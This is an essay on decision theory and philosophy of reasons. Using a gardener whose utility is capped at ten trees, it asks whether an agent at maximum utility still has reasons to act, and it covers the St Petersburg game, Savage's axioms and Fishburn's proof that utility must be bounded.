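# Reasons for action when utility is bounded or already at its maximum

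## Utility, ceilings and reasons: the terms of the question

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. It uses a utility function to give each outcome a numerical score, then ranks an agent's options by their probability-weighted average scores. Some utility functions have an upper limit. An agent with such a function may reach a point where nothing it can do will raise its score, and it is then unclear whether the agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another. Philosophers have long held that people do some things for their own sake rather than for their results, so the agent may still have such a reason when it has nothing further to gain. Whether a utility function can represent reasons of this kind, if they exist, is a separate question.

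A small example brings out both problems. A gardener wants ten living trees. An eleventh would add nothing for her, and each tree short of ten is an equal loss. Her utility function is

u = min(trees, 10) / 10

which means: take the number of trees or the number ten, whichever is smaller, and divide by ten. Seven trees score 0.7, ten trees score 1, and fifty trees also score 1. She now has her ten trees, and they are in no danger. A neighbour helped her with them. Thanking him will change nothing about the trees: none will live or die by it. Does she have a reason to thank him, and can her utility function show it?

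Most people would say yes to the first half without much thought, but the function gives 1 whether or not she thanks him.

### How the scores work

Expected-utility theory describes a decision in terms of acts, which the agent can choose, states of the world, which she cannot control, and outcomes, which result from an act and a state together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is, in slightly simplified notation,

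EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × u(o)

For each possible outcome o, one multiplies its utility by the probability that it will come about if the agent does A, and then one adds up the results. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read "if the agent does A", but nothing in the gardener's case turns on that dispute.)

Suppose that last year she had nine trees and one sapling, which had a 70% chance of surviving if she planted it. Planting it had an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, compared with 0.9 for leaving it in its pot, so she had good reason to plant it. This year she has ten trees safe in the ground and a utility of 1 already. Planting the same sapling would have an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, which is no higher. Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, or any of the acts tied for highest. She may therefore plant the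 sapling or not, and thank the neighbour or not.

The scores contain more information than a ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry with empty hands scores 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each changes no choice. A scale on which ten trees scored 300 would describe the gardener just as well as one on which they scored 1, provided all her other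 scores were converted in the same way. On every such scale, no outcome scores higher than ten trees.

The theory also doesn't specify what the scores must reflect. According to the short definition of an expected-utility agent on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on AI safety, utilities can reflect selfishness, altruism or a liking for paperclips. A gardener could care about gratitude as well as trees. The gardener in the example has a function that counts only trees, and part of the dispute is whether that function describes her fully. The nature of the scores is also disputed. Most contemporary decision theorists treat them as a summary of preferences, but some, such as the philosopher John Broome, treat them as a measure of how good outcomes are.

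### Bounded, capped and at the ceiling

A utility function is bounded above if no outcome scores more than some finite number, whether or not any outcome reaches that number. It is capped if some outcome reaches its highest value and going beyond that outcome adds no utility. An agent is at the ceiling when every option now open to it has the highest possible expected utility.

A function can be bounded without having a maximum. If the gardener's utility were trees / (trees + 1), her score would stay below 1 however many trees she had, but each new tree would raise it a little, so she would always have a reason to plant another. With her actual function, she no longer has that reason once she has ten trees.

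Being at the ceiling also requires more than having maximum utility now, because every option open to the agent must lead to the maximum. A gardener who owns ten trees and is really free to cut one down is not at the ceiling in this sense, since that option leads to a utility of 0.9. The example avoids this by giving her only two options, thanking and not thanking, neither of which affects the trees. Real agents are seldom in this position, and an agent with a bounded utility function can be in several situations that only resemble it.

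### Means, ends and parts

People value some things for what they lead to and other things for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the question of why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. At some point in this chain, the answer has to be that something is simply good, since if everything derived its goodness from something else, there would be no goodness to derive. The thing at the end of the chain has final value, which some writers call terminal value. The things before it have instrumental value insofar as their goodness comes from what they bring about.

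Expected-utility theory has this division built into it. Outcomes are the things an agent prefers non-instrumentally, and acts are those she prefers instrumentally, for the outcomes they may produce. Thanking the neighbour can therefore affect the gardener's expected utility only through its effect on the trees, because her utility function depends on nothing else.

Many writers use "intrinsic value" for what stands at the end of the chain. Others object that the phrase runs two ideas together. Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between goodness a thing has in itself and goodness it gets from elsewhere. Langton (2007) reports Korsgaard's view that moral philosophy has got into a mess by missing this. Korsgaard's own example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which she thinks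 can be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Shelly Kagan has suggested the same of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is unremarkable in itself, and its value depends on its history, which is a relation to something else, but one might still value it as an end. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), state the general thesis that some final values are not intrinsic.

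The gardener's thanks look like a case of this kind. The same words would be pointless if said to a stranger who had not helped her, so whatever value they have depends on what the neighbour did. Someone who rejects Korsgaard's separation, and holds that all final value is intrinsic, can still say that thanking him is worth doing for its own sake. On this view, the valuable thing is the whole state of affairs in which she thanks a man who helped her. That state of affairs includes the help, so its value is intrinsic. Which description is right depends on what sort of thing can have value, and philosophers disagree about that. The gardener example requires only that value can be final while depending on the past.

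In its narrow sense, "instrumental" covers only causal means. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, points out that people also value things for the sake of other things in non-causal ways. A cook values a cup of sugar for the sake of a cake, though the sugar is more a part of the cake than a cause of it. A miner values a canary as a sign that the air is safe. An act can contribute to an outcome in the same way as the sugar. If the gardener wants the season to end well, and part of its ending well is that she has thanked the people who helped, then her thanks make a constitutive contribution, meaning that they are part of the result and don't cause it.

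The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) raises a separate question about things people value for their own sake: is one ultimately concerned for the thing itself, or does it add value to something larger? The gardener might value thanking the neighbour as an end and still do it for the neighbour's sake, not for the sake of the thanks.

### What a reason is, and what it can do

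A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason, or motive, is a consideration on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also be her motive. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. His ownership would explain why she introduced the tax, but it would not be a normative reason to do so.

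The question about the gardener concerns normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action. She may well thank her neighbour out of habit, or because someone is watching, and a psychologist could explain her behaviour without deciding whether she had a normative reason for it. A normative reason can also be outweighed. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment it would cause someone is a better reason to keep quiet. The claim that she has a reason to thank him is therefore weaker than the claim that she ought to.

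Reasons also differ in whether ignoring them is a mistake. A requiring reason makes it a mistake not to act, at least when nothing outweighs it. A permitting reason makes an act intelligible, but someone who does otherwise has made no mistake. Mullins (2021), in *Formalizing Reasons, Oughts, and Requirements*, gives the example of a free weekend. Going to the beach would bring far more pleasure than staying at home, which is a strong reason to go, yet it does not seem irrational or wrong to stay in. Mullins takes this as evidence that the difference between requiring and permitting reasons is not one of strength, since a strong reason can fail to require anything. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought it a basic belief of practical life that people usually face many options that it would make sense to take but not be against reason to pass up.

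Much of this literature uses "justifying" where this report uses "permitting", and the two words differ slightly in meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, a reason's justifying weight is how good it is at making an option permissible, and its requiring weight is how good it is at making a permissible option required. Suppose someone could spend money on a meal out or give it to a charity that would feed five hungry children. Her enjoyment is commonly judged enough to make the meal permissible, but it would not require her to eat out even if the charity could feed only one child. In this case, her enjoyment has to justify the meal despite a serious reason to donate. The gardener has no reason against thanking the neighbour, so a permitting reason in her case only has to give the act a point.

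The idea that reasons have two kinds of weight owes most to the philosopher Joshua Gert. His central claim, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Brute Rationality*, is that however strong the justification for an act, its strength alone never shows that the act is required. Berker objects in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that one cannot define a reason's weight by the overall verdict it tends to produce, and that the proposed rules for combining the two weights lead to wildly implausible verdicts about particular cases. This is an objection to sorting the weights of reasons into two kinds, and it leaves in place the difference between an act one must do and an act one may do. We need only that difference to ask whether the gardener makes a mistake if she says nothing to her neighbour.

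A tie in expected utility does not answer this. It permits her to thank him, but only because no alternative is better, and it permits her to count the fence posts on the same ground. A permitting reason, by contrast, counts in favor of the act itself.

### What "not a means to further utility" can mean

The claim that the gardener should thank her neighbour even though it will get her no further utility may mean any of three things, and the question about her utility function has a different answer for each.

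One reading is that she values thanking him as part of the outcome. She wants ten trees and a neighbour who has been thanked, and the thanks are a constitutive contribution, like the sugar in the cake. On this reading, the formula min(trees, 10) / 10 leaves out the thanks. A fuller function would score the outcome with thanks above the outcome without, and ordinary expected utility theory would then recommend thanking him. But it would also follow that she was below her ceiling when she had ten trees and had not yet thanked him, even though the incomplete formula put her at the maximum.

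Or the function may be complete, and there may still be a reason for the act even though it raises no score. Caring about a thing can involve more than wanting there to be enough of it. Some philosophers hold that reasons can come from respect for what is valuable as well as from the prospect of producing more of it, and thanking the man who looked after the trees might be a way of taking the trees seriously. The reason would then come from the same concern that the function represents, even though the function measures only how well things turn out for the trees.

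The remaining possibility is that the reason does not come from the utility function. The neighbour helped the gardener, and that may count in favour of thanking him whatever she wants. Philosophers have long disputed whether there can be such reasons. According to desire-based accounts, a fact is a reason for someone to act only if it helps to explain how the act would achieve something she desires. For example, the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go to the party because Ronnie wants to dance. If the gardener desired nothing but her ten trees, she would have no reason to thank anyone on such an account. Value-based accounts instead tie reasons to what is good, and other philosophers think that counting in favour is too basic to explain in other terms. Either view allows the neighbour's help to be a reason by itself, even if it does not appear in a utility function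 that accurately describes everything the gardener wants.

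## Whether a utility function gives reasons or only describes preferences

The gardener's utility function gives ten trees a score of 1. That score might only describe her preferences, or it might measure something that makes ten trees worth preferring. Decision theorists disagree about which is right, and the answer affects what it means for her to be at maximum utility.

### Scores built from preferences

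On the representational view, a utility function only summarises preferences that the agent already has. The view draws on mathematical results called representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous one in 1947. It assumes that an agent's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, one of which is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem shows that one can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

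To score seven trees for the gardener, we can fix the scale by giving no trees a score of 0 and ten trees a score of 1. We then offer her a choice between seven trees for certain and a gamble that gives her ten trees with probability p and otherwise none. She will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and the seven trees if p is close to 0. *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning* (Thalos 2017) describes an axiom of continuity, which guarantees that she will be indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 0.7, seven trees score 0.7, since the gamble is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. She is indifferent between ten trees and eleven, so eleven also score 1.

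So seven trees score more than six because she prefers seven, and it would be circular to tell her she ought to prefer seven because they score more. Johanna Thoma notes in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that this majority view is especially common among economists.

If a utility function only describes preferences, it is not a source of reasons, whether or not it is bounded. Some sets of axioms require utility to be bounded, but this limits which preferences fit together and doesn't mean that nothing more is worth doing. When the gardener's utility is at its maximum, there is nothing she prefers to what she has. If she would rather thank her neighbour than not, the formula that counts only trees is incomplete. If she is indifferent, the formula is correct to give both options the same score. But the equal scores don't show that she has no reason to thank him, just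 as a complete list of the books she wants to read doesn't show that no other book is worth reading.

Much depends on what a preference is. Hoffmann's *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations* (2009) uses the name "axiomatic utility" for an economic theory in which preferences are hypothetical choices, so that preferring A to B just means that one would choose A over B. Broome (1999) points out in *Ethics out of Economics* that this definition needs repair, because someone who is indifferent between two things will also choose one of them. The gardener's thanks would therefore not prove that she preferred thanking. An observer who counted every act as proof of a preference could never find anyone acting when their utility was already at its maximum, but only because the observer could fit a utility function to any behaviour. Sugden (1991) makes a similar complaint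 about rationality, arguing that if choices are rational whenever some theory can predict them, the expression "rational-choice theory" is a tautology.

### Scores that measure goodness or desire

On the substantive view, utility measures something that explains or justifies preference. One candidate is goodness. Broome points out that the axioms concern only the form of a relation, so they would work equally well for any other relation with that form. One can replace "she prefers A to B" with "A is better for her than B", or with "A is better than B", and keep the theorems. The resulting numbers still summarise a relation, but the relation is now betterness, and the fact that A is better than B can be a reason to prefer A.

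Broome thinks economists confuse what a person prefers with what is better for her because they use the word "utility" for both. He prefers to brush his teeth thoroughly because he thinks it is good for them, but his dentist has hinted that he is wearing them out. If the dentist is right, what he prefers is worse for him. Likewise, a person could have everything she prefers and still fall short of the maximum of what is good for her.

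On the other interpretation, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adopts, utility measures how strongly the agent wants something. Someone who holds this view needs a reason to average utilities, since the numbers no longer come from a theorem that guarantees the averages will work. The textbook first argues that a sensible rule must consider every possible outcome of an act and weight each in proportion to its probability.

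This argument places stricter requirements on an agent than the representational view does. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who wants only cookies, wants each one equally, and can trade 40 cookies for an even chance of 100. If utility measures how strongly it wants cookies, each cookie adds the same amount, so the gamble is worth 50 cookies and the monster must accept. Thoma thinks it could reasonably refuse. On the representational view, it can refuse and still maximise expected utility, because the refusal is part of the evidence from which we infer its utilities. Those utilities might even be bounded, although the monster wants each new cookie as much as the last.

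If utility measures goodness, an agent whose utility is at its maximum can do nothing to make things better. That leaves her with no reason to do one thing rather than another only if every reason is a reason to bring about more value. Broome gives an example in which that assumption seems false. A river is about to burst its banks on one side of a valley. The government can prevent the flood with expensive works, and all the farmers will then pay a tax and remain modestly prosperous. Without the works, half the farmers will be ruined and the other half will grow rich. Broome asks his readers to adjust the details until they are sure that building the works is better. But each farmer optimistically expects the flood to hit the other side, so they would all rather take the risk. Broome is inclined to think that the government should not build the works, because everyone is against it, even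 though building them would be better.

Someone who thinks all reasons come from goodness can reply that it is bad to override everybody's wishes. If that is bad enough, building is no longer the better option, and if it isn't, the government should build after all. Broome answers that anyone who believes in democracy will sometimes think one option is best but that another, which the majority wants, should come about. This shows that the position is coherent, but not that it is true. The same disagreement arises over the gardener. If gratitude makes the world better, she is below the ceiling of goodness until she thanks her neighbour. If it doesn't, she can have a reason to thank him only if some reasons, like the farmers' votes in Broome's example, do not depend on making things better.

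### Is it a theory of means and ends?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes expected-utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means taking good means to one's ends, whatever they are. If the theory is only about means, it may seem unable to account for an act that is not a means to anything.

Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, contrasts two views of the sense in which expected-utility theory describes reason. The philosopher David Gauthier holds that the theory puts into practice the idea that reason's only role is instrumental. The statistician Leonard Savage suggests that it is a "formal" description of reasoning rather than an instrumental one. Hampton concludes that it fails as a theory of reason.

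The gardener could want to thank her neighbour for its own sake on either reading, but neither gives her a reason to have that end. Hampton (1992), in *Rational Choice and the Law*, explains the instrumental conception that most rational choice theorists hold, in which people's basic ends come from desires or emotions and reason can assess only what they pursue as a means to those ends. If thanking the neighbour is one of the gardener's basic ends, reason can neither recommend it nor criticise it. The formal reading requires only that her preferences be consistent with one another, and a preference for thanking him can be as consistent with the others as a preference for trees.

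In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Hampton later questioned whether desires are enough even for instrumental reasons. She argued against the assumption that we can understand such reasons without appealing to some objective authority. A utility function shows which act would best serve the gardener's ends, but it does not establish that she ought to do what serves them. Defenders of the instrumental conception reply that this "ought" is no more mysterious than the one in deductive logic, where people ought to accept what follows from their beliefs. If Hampton is right, the function does not supply a reason by itself even when the gardener has only nine trees.

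Other critics accept that reason should find the best means but deny that the theory finds them. Thalos is one, and she suggests that Hampton can be read as another. She discusses a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, who would win $200 or lose $100 on a fair coin toss. The colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take a hundred. Samuelson thought this inconsistent. Thalos disagrees, because a person can treat the hundred bets as a single package, which has only about one chance in two thousand of losing money overall. She argues that the theory scores each option against the agent's present goals and opportunities and leaves out how her decisions work together over a lifetime. Her objection is to how the theory selects means, so it doesn't support the idea that some reasons are not about means.

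### Whether a gamble can be an end

Thoma's own argument bears more directly on that idea. She asks which of an agent's attitudes define her ends, and in particular whether the agent cares only about the outcomes of a gamble or can also care about the gamble itself. Her example is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
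|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A, because B makes them rich for certain, and prefer C to D, because C offers a much larger prize at almost the same odds. If money is all that matters in the outcomes, no utility function is consistent with both preferences. A and B differ only on tickets 90 to 100, and so do C and D. On those eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Expected-utility theory requires separability, which means that the results on the other 89 tickets must not affect the choice.

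To examine whether breaking this rule is irrational, Thoma considers an agent called Frieda, who has the common preferences. Frieda wants lottery C, but need not make her final choice until she knows whether the ticket is one of the last eleven. She foresees that if it is, she will want the sure million and switch to D, so she pays a small fee in advance to bind herself to C. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up slightly poorer than if she had stuck to C without paying.

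If Frieda's attitudes to gambles are among her ends, she has made no mistake, because at each moment she chose the gamble she liked best. But one could defend almost any choice this way. Someone who liked certainty enough could choose a safe option that was sure to turn out worse than a risky one. If only outcomes are among her ends, paying the fee is a mistake, but Frieda can avoid it by sticking to C despite her later preference. Her ends allow this, because someone who cares only about outcomes can, within limits, be cautious or bold. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality does not require separability under either standard, and so allows more than expected-utility theory does. She doesn't say which standard is correct, though she advises anyone who wants to defend the theory to count only outcomes as ends.

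The choice of standard makes a difference when utility is already at its maximum. Suppose the gardener has a spare sapling that two neighbours would both like. Her function counts only her own ten trees, so the outcome scores 1 whoever gets the sapling. If only outcomes matter, she has no reason to toss a coin instead of giving it to whoever lives nearer. If she can also care about the gamble itself, she may want to toss the coin to give them equal chances, even though this doesn't lead to a better result. Defenders of the theory usually answer by adding the coin toss to the description of the outcome, so that "he got it by a fair toss" scores more than "he got it". Thoma warns that if they do this without limit, the theory can no longer give much structure to choice.

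### The objection that everyone acts to get utility

Some people will suspect that the gardener thanks her neighbour to get utility. In *Reasons, Actions, Expected Utility, Motivations*, Marrone (2024) expresses this suspicion by asking about any act that someone expects to maximise her utility, "What other reason, after all, should have led you to perform it?" He then rejects the idea that all reasons are of this kind and argues that norms also give people reasons to act.

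If utility is a score built from preferences, the suspicion rests on mistaking a score for a goal. Saying that the gardener maximises her utility then means only that she does what she prefers. Her goal is to have ten trees, and the score measures how well she is achieving it. Imagine that last year, instead of planting the sapling, she could have taken a pill that made her perfectly content with nine trees. If her goal had been a high score, the pill would have been the better choice, because it would have guaranteed her the maximum on her new scale. But she wanted a tenth tree. By the preferences she had at the time, the pill would not have raised her score, so planting the sapling was the better choice.

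The objection has more content if utility is a feeling such as pleasure, as it was for the early utilitarians. Hoffmann notes that John Stuart Mill's broad notion of pleasure lets a utilitarian say that a mother who makes a sacrifice for her child suffers less than she would have if she had left the child without help. That may well be true of most mothers, but it does not follow that they make sacrifices in order to suffer less.

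In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper distinguishes two senses of "instrumental". One thing is *structurally* instrumental to another if the second is a separate consequence of the first. A person's pursuit of something is *intentionally* instrumental if she pursues it only because she believes it will result in something else. A deep friendship may always come with happiness and be part of what that happiness consists in, so it is not structurally a means to happiness. Someone could still keep up the friendship only for the happiness, which would make her pursuit intentionally instrumental. According to Piper, classical utility theory treats the pursuit of every end as intentionally instrumental, which would make the gardener's wish for trees as self-regarding as her thanks. Thanking her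 neighbour always pleases her, but this does not show that she does it only for the pleasure. To establish that, one would have to know whether she would still thank him if she expected no pleasure from it.

The concept of action does not settle the matter either. Piper gives the example of raising one's arm. A person may do this to catch a waiter's eye, but she may also just want to raise her arm, and then her end is the movement itself rather than something it produces.

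Piper also argues that maximising utility cannot be a supreme goal that everyone always has. To rank a goal above her others, an agent must be able to compare it with them and consider giving it up, which she cannot do with a goal she is bound to have. Piper concludes that the claim that everyone has this goal is either inconsistent or empty. A hedonist could deny that ranking a goal first requires being able to consider giving it up, since a person might put pleasure first in every choice without ever asking whether she should. The charge of emptiness is harder to answer, because if whatever people do counts as pursuing utility, the claim does not explain why they do it.

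Those who think utility is a real psychological quantity, namely strength of desire, have the best reply. They can agree that nobody has to aim at utility, since on their view it measures how strongly a person wants the things she does aim at, including acts she wants to perform for their own sake. Saying that the gardener did what she most wanted would then be a real explanation of her behaviour, and it could be false, for instance if she thanked her neighbour out of mere habit. They can add that if she thanked him on purpose when she could as easily have said nothing, she must have wanted to thank him more. Her true utility function would then score thanking him higher, so she was not already at its maximum.

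This is a good argument about what moves people to act, but whether the neighbour's help is a reason to thank him is a separate question. The answer depends on what the gardener wants only under a desire-based account of reasons.

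## How to tell whether an agent is at its ceiling

Suppose the gardener's utility function is complete, and she cares only about having ten trees. To tell whether she is at her ceiling, we need to know whether any outcome reaches the function's upper limit, and how likely each of her options is to lead to such an outcome. An agent whose utility has an upper limit often has very little left to gain, which is easy to mistake for having nothing left to gain.

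### Why utility might have an upper limit

The gardener's utility has a limit because she wants only ten trees. Some theorists have argued that every rational agent's utility must have one, whatever the agent wants. The argument began with the St Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the player wins 2 trees. If it happens on the second she wins 4, on the third 8, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. For a player whose utility is simply the number of trees she has, the game adds an expected utility of

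(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so she should give up any number of trees to play once, even though she has a 7 in 8 chance of winning eight trees or fewer.

Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that an addition to someone's wealth matters less to her the more she already has. He proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, which makes the expected utility of this game finite. But if heads on toss n wins e^(2^n) trees, the logarithm of the prize is 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite again. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits the mathematician Karl Menger with seeing the general problem in 1934. If a utility function is unbounded, there are always prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a game with these prizes has infinite expected utility,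 so only a bounded function rules out every game of this kind.

An infinite expected utility is not in itself a contradiction, because every prize in the game is finite, but a problem arises when an agent has to compare two such games. Savage's axioms, published in 1954, derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among acts. They require her to rank every pair of acts, including acts with infinitely many possible prizes. They also require her utilities to be bounded, which Savage did not foresee and Peter Fishburn proved in 1970.

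The proof assumes that utility is unbounded and derives a contradiction. Suppose the player whose utility equals her number of trees compares the St Petersburg game with an improved version that pays 3 trees instead of 2 for heads on the first toss. She must prefer the original game to any fixed number of trees, because of how it compares with a limited game that pays the same prizes up to some maximum, and only that maximum for any longer run of tosses. If the maximum is high enough, the limited game has a higher expected utility than a million trees, or any other fixed number. The full game never pays less than the limited one, so she must like it at least as much. The same reasoning applies to the improved game.

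The key step uses Savage's seventh axiom, which says that if an agent likes one act at least as much as every outcome a second act could yield, she must like the first act at least as much as the second. The player prefers the original game to 3 trees, to 4 trees, and to every other prize in the improved game, so she must like the original at least as much as the improved game. For the same reason, she must like the improved game at least as much as the original, so she is indifferent between them. But the games differ only if the first toss is heads, and then the improved game gives one more tree, so Savage's other axioms require her to prefer it. She cannot both prefer it and be indifferent, so her utility cannot be unbounded above. A mirror-image argument shows that it must also have a lower limit.

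### Whether the axioms should change

One can accept this proof and conclude that something is wrong with the axioms. Wakker thinks the main fault is completeness, the requirement to rank every pair of acts. Once utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to rank them all. He therefore requires a complete ranking only among acts with finite expected utility, keeps Savage's other postulates, and shows that utility can then be unbounded. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) had already relaxed completeness for the same purpose. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) also gave axioms that allow utility to be unbounded, in this case for preferences among probability distributions.

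Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, traces the bound to two features of Savage's set-up. The possible states can be divided into infinitely many events, each with positive probability, and any assignment of outcomes to those events counts as an act. These features guarantee that the acts an agent with unbounded utility must rank include St Petersburg games. Cassese finds it hardly plausible that real people have complete preferences over so many acts.

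The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* defends a similar revision with an analogy from calculus. Some functions, such as the sine function, have no integral over the whole number line, and mathematicians accept this without concluding that the real numbers must be bounded. The post argues that some infinite games likewise have no expected utility. A commenter objects that people give some credence to being offered such games and can say what they would choose. The commenter compares setting those choices aside to claiming to have a perfect voting system after excluding all the elections in which it fails. The author replies that preferences about these games cannot satisfy Savage's axioms either. That is true for someone with unbounded utility, but a person with bounded utility can rank all these games and satisfy every axiom.

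An agent can therefore have unbounded utility or a complete ranking, but not both. The argument doesn't show that every rational agent must choose bounded utility. Nor does it show that an agent with bounded utility can reach her limit, since Fishburn's theorem allows functions that keep rising towards a limit without reaching it.

### Four situations near the top

A second gardener has a function of that sort. She always wants more trees, but each new tree matters half as much to her as the one before. Her utility for n trees is

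u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n)

One tree scores 0.5, two score 0.75, and no number of trees scores 1. If she has ten trees, an eleventh would raise her utility by 2^(−11), or 1/2048. That number is small only because of our choice of unit, which is arbitrary. If we multiply all her scores by 2048, the eleventh tree adds exactly 1.

The eleventh tree's value relative to other changes is the same on every scale. It matters half as much to her as the tenth did and 1/1024 as much as the first. If planting it might kill all eleven trees, she should plant it only if the chance of that is below 1 in 2047. She is close to her ceiling but will never reach it, so another tree is always a small gain, and expected-utility theory requires her to accept a healthy sapling when doing so has no downside.

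The first gardener, who wants only ten trees, can reach her highest utility without knowing that she has. After a storm, she thinks there is a 2% chance that it killed one of her ten trees. If she stays in bed, her expected utility is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998. If she goes out to look, and can replace a dead tree at once, it is 1. She therefore has a reason to look even if all ten trees are alive. An agent is at its ceiling only when its expected utility is at its maximum, and expected utility depends on the agent's probabilities, so she can have everything she wants and still be below her ceiling. Few agents are completely certain that they have succeeded, and doubts like hers can keep an agent with a capped goal busy for a long time.

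Now suppose she has checked and is certain about the trees, but a neighbour asks to light a bonfire beside them. She thinks the fire has a 5% chance of killing one tree, which she could not replace. Agreeing has an expected utility of 0.995 and refusing has one of 1, so she has a strict reason to refuse even though she can't gain anything. Many maintenance tasks, such as watering the trees and mending the fence, also prevent losses. An observer who saw her working hard in the garden would be wrong to infer that her utility was below its maximum.

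In the original situation, she chooses between thanking the neighbour and saying nothing, and the trees are safe either way. Both options score 1, so her utility function cannot guide her choice. This is the only one of the four situations in which she is at her ceiling.

The bonfire can lead to the same problem. She might refuse it politely or rudely, and if this makes no difference to the trees, both refusals score 1. Her function rules out the bonfire but gives her no way to choose between the two refusals. Even so, she is not at her ceiling, because the bonfire scores lower.

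A tie can also occur below the maximum. If she had only nine trees and no way to get another, thanking the neighbour and saying nothing would both score 0.9, because her function gives no weight to thanks at any level of success. But a new option, such as the offer of a sapling, could then give her something better to do, which no new option could if she had ten safe trees.

### How a limit affects gambles

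An upper limit on utility has a large effect on which risks an agent will take. Suppose the second gardener can stake her ten trees for a chance to win a billion, and will be left with none if she loses. A billion trees score almost exactly 1 and no trees score 0, so the expected utility of the gamble is almost exactly her probability of winning. Keeping ten trees scores 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999, so she should gamble only if her chance of winning is greater than about 0.999. If her utility were the number of trees, she should gamble at any chance better than 1 in 100 million.

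She is less cautious with smaller stakes. A billion trees would raise her utility by almost 2^(−10), which is also what she would lose if she went from ten trees to nine. She should therefore stake one tree on the prize only if her chance of winning is better than 1/2. For a stake of two trees the chance must be better than 3/4, and for k trees it must be better than

1 − 2^(−k)

A larger prize would make almost no difference to these figures. The St Petersburg game isn't worth much to her either. If she had no trees, playing it would have an expected utility of about 0.859, so she should prefer three trees for certain, which have a utility of 0.875.

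An agent whose utility has an upper limit can still be willing to gamble below it. The first gardener's utility rises by the same amount with every tree up to the tenth. If she had five trees, she would be indifferent between keeping them and taking an even chance of having ten or none, since both have an expected utility of 0.5. Once she has ten, she should refuse any gamble with a positive probability of leaving her with fewer, because no prize could raise her utility further. The second gardener would still accept a small risk for a large enough prize, because more trees would be better for her.

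### Why the highest expected utility requires certainty

The first gardener's refusal is an example of a general rule. Under ordinary probability theory, an option has the highest possible expected utility only if it leads to one of the best outcomes with probability 1.

To prove this, let M be the highest utility any outcome can have, and let the shortfall of an outcome be M minus its utility. The shortfall is zero for the best outcomes and positive for all others. The expected utility of an option is M minus its expected shortfall, so it equals M only if the expected shortfall is zero.

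If the option has finitely many possible outcomes, its expected shortfall is the sum of each outcome's shortfall multiplied by its probability. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. In that case, every outcome with a positive shortfall has a probability of zero, and the best outcomes have a combined probability of 1.

If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the proof needs another step. For any whole number k, the expected shortfall is at least 1/k times the probability that the shortfall is 1/k or more:

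expected shortfall ≥ (1/k) × P(shortfall ≥ 1/k)

If the left side is zero, the probability on the right must also be zero. So the probability of a shortfall of 1 or more is zero, as is the probability of a shortfall of 1/2 or more, and so on for every k. Any positive shortfall is at least 1/k for some k. In ordinary probability theory, if each event in a sequence has probability zero, the probability that at least one of them occurs is also zero. The probability of any shortfall is therefore zero.

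It follows from the proof that an agent is at her ceiling only if each of her options gives the best outcomes a probability of 1. If even one option has a one in a billion chance of something worse, she is not at her ceiling, because she has a strict reason to avoid that option if she can. The proof also confirms that the second gardener can never have an expected utility of 1. Every number of trees has a utility below 1, so each of her options has a positive expected shortfall.

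### When a better option has the same expected utility

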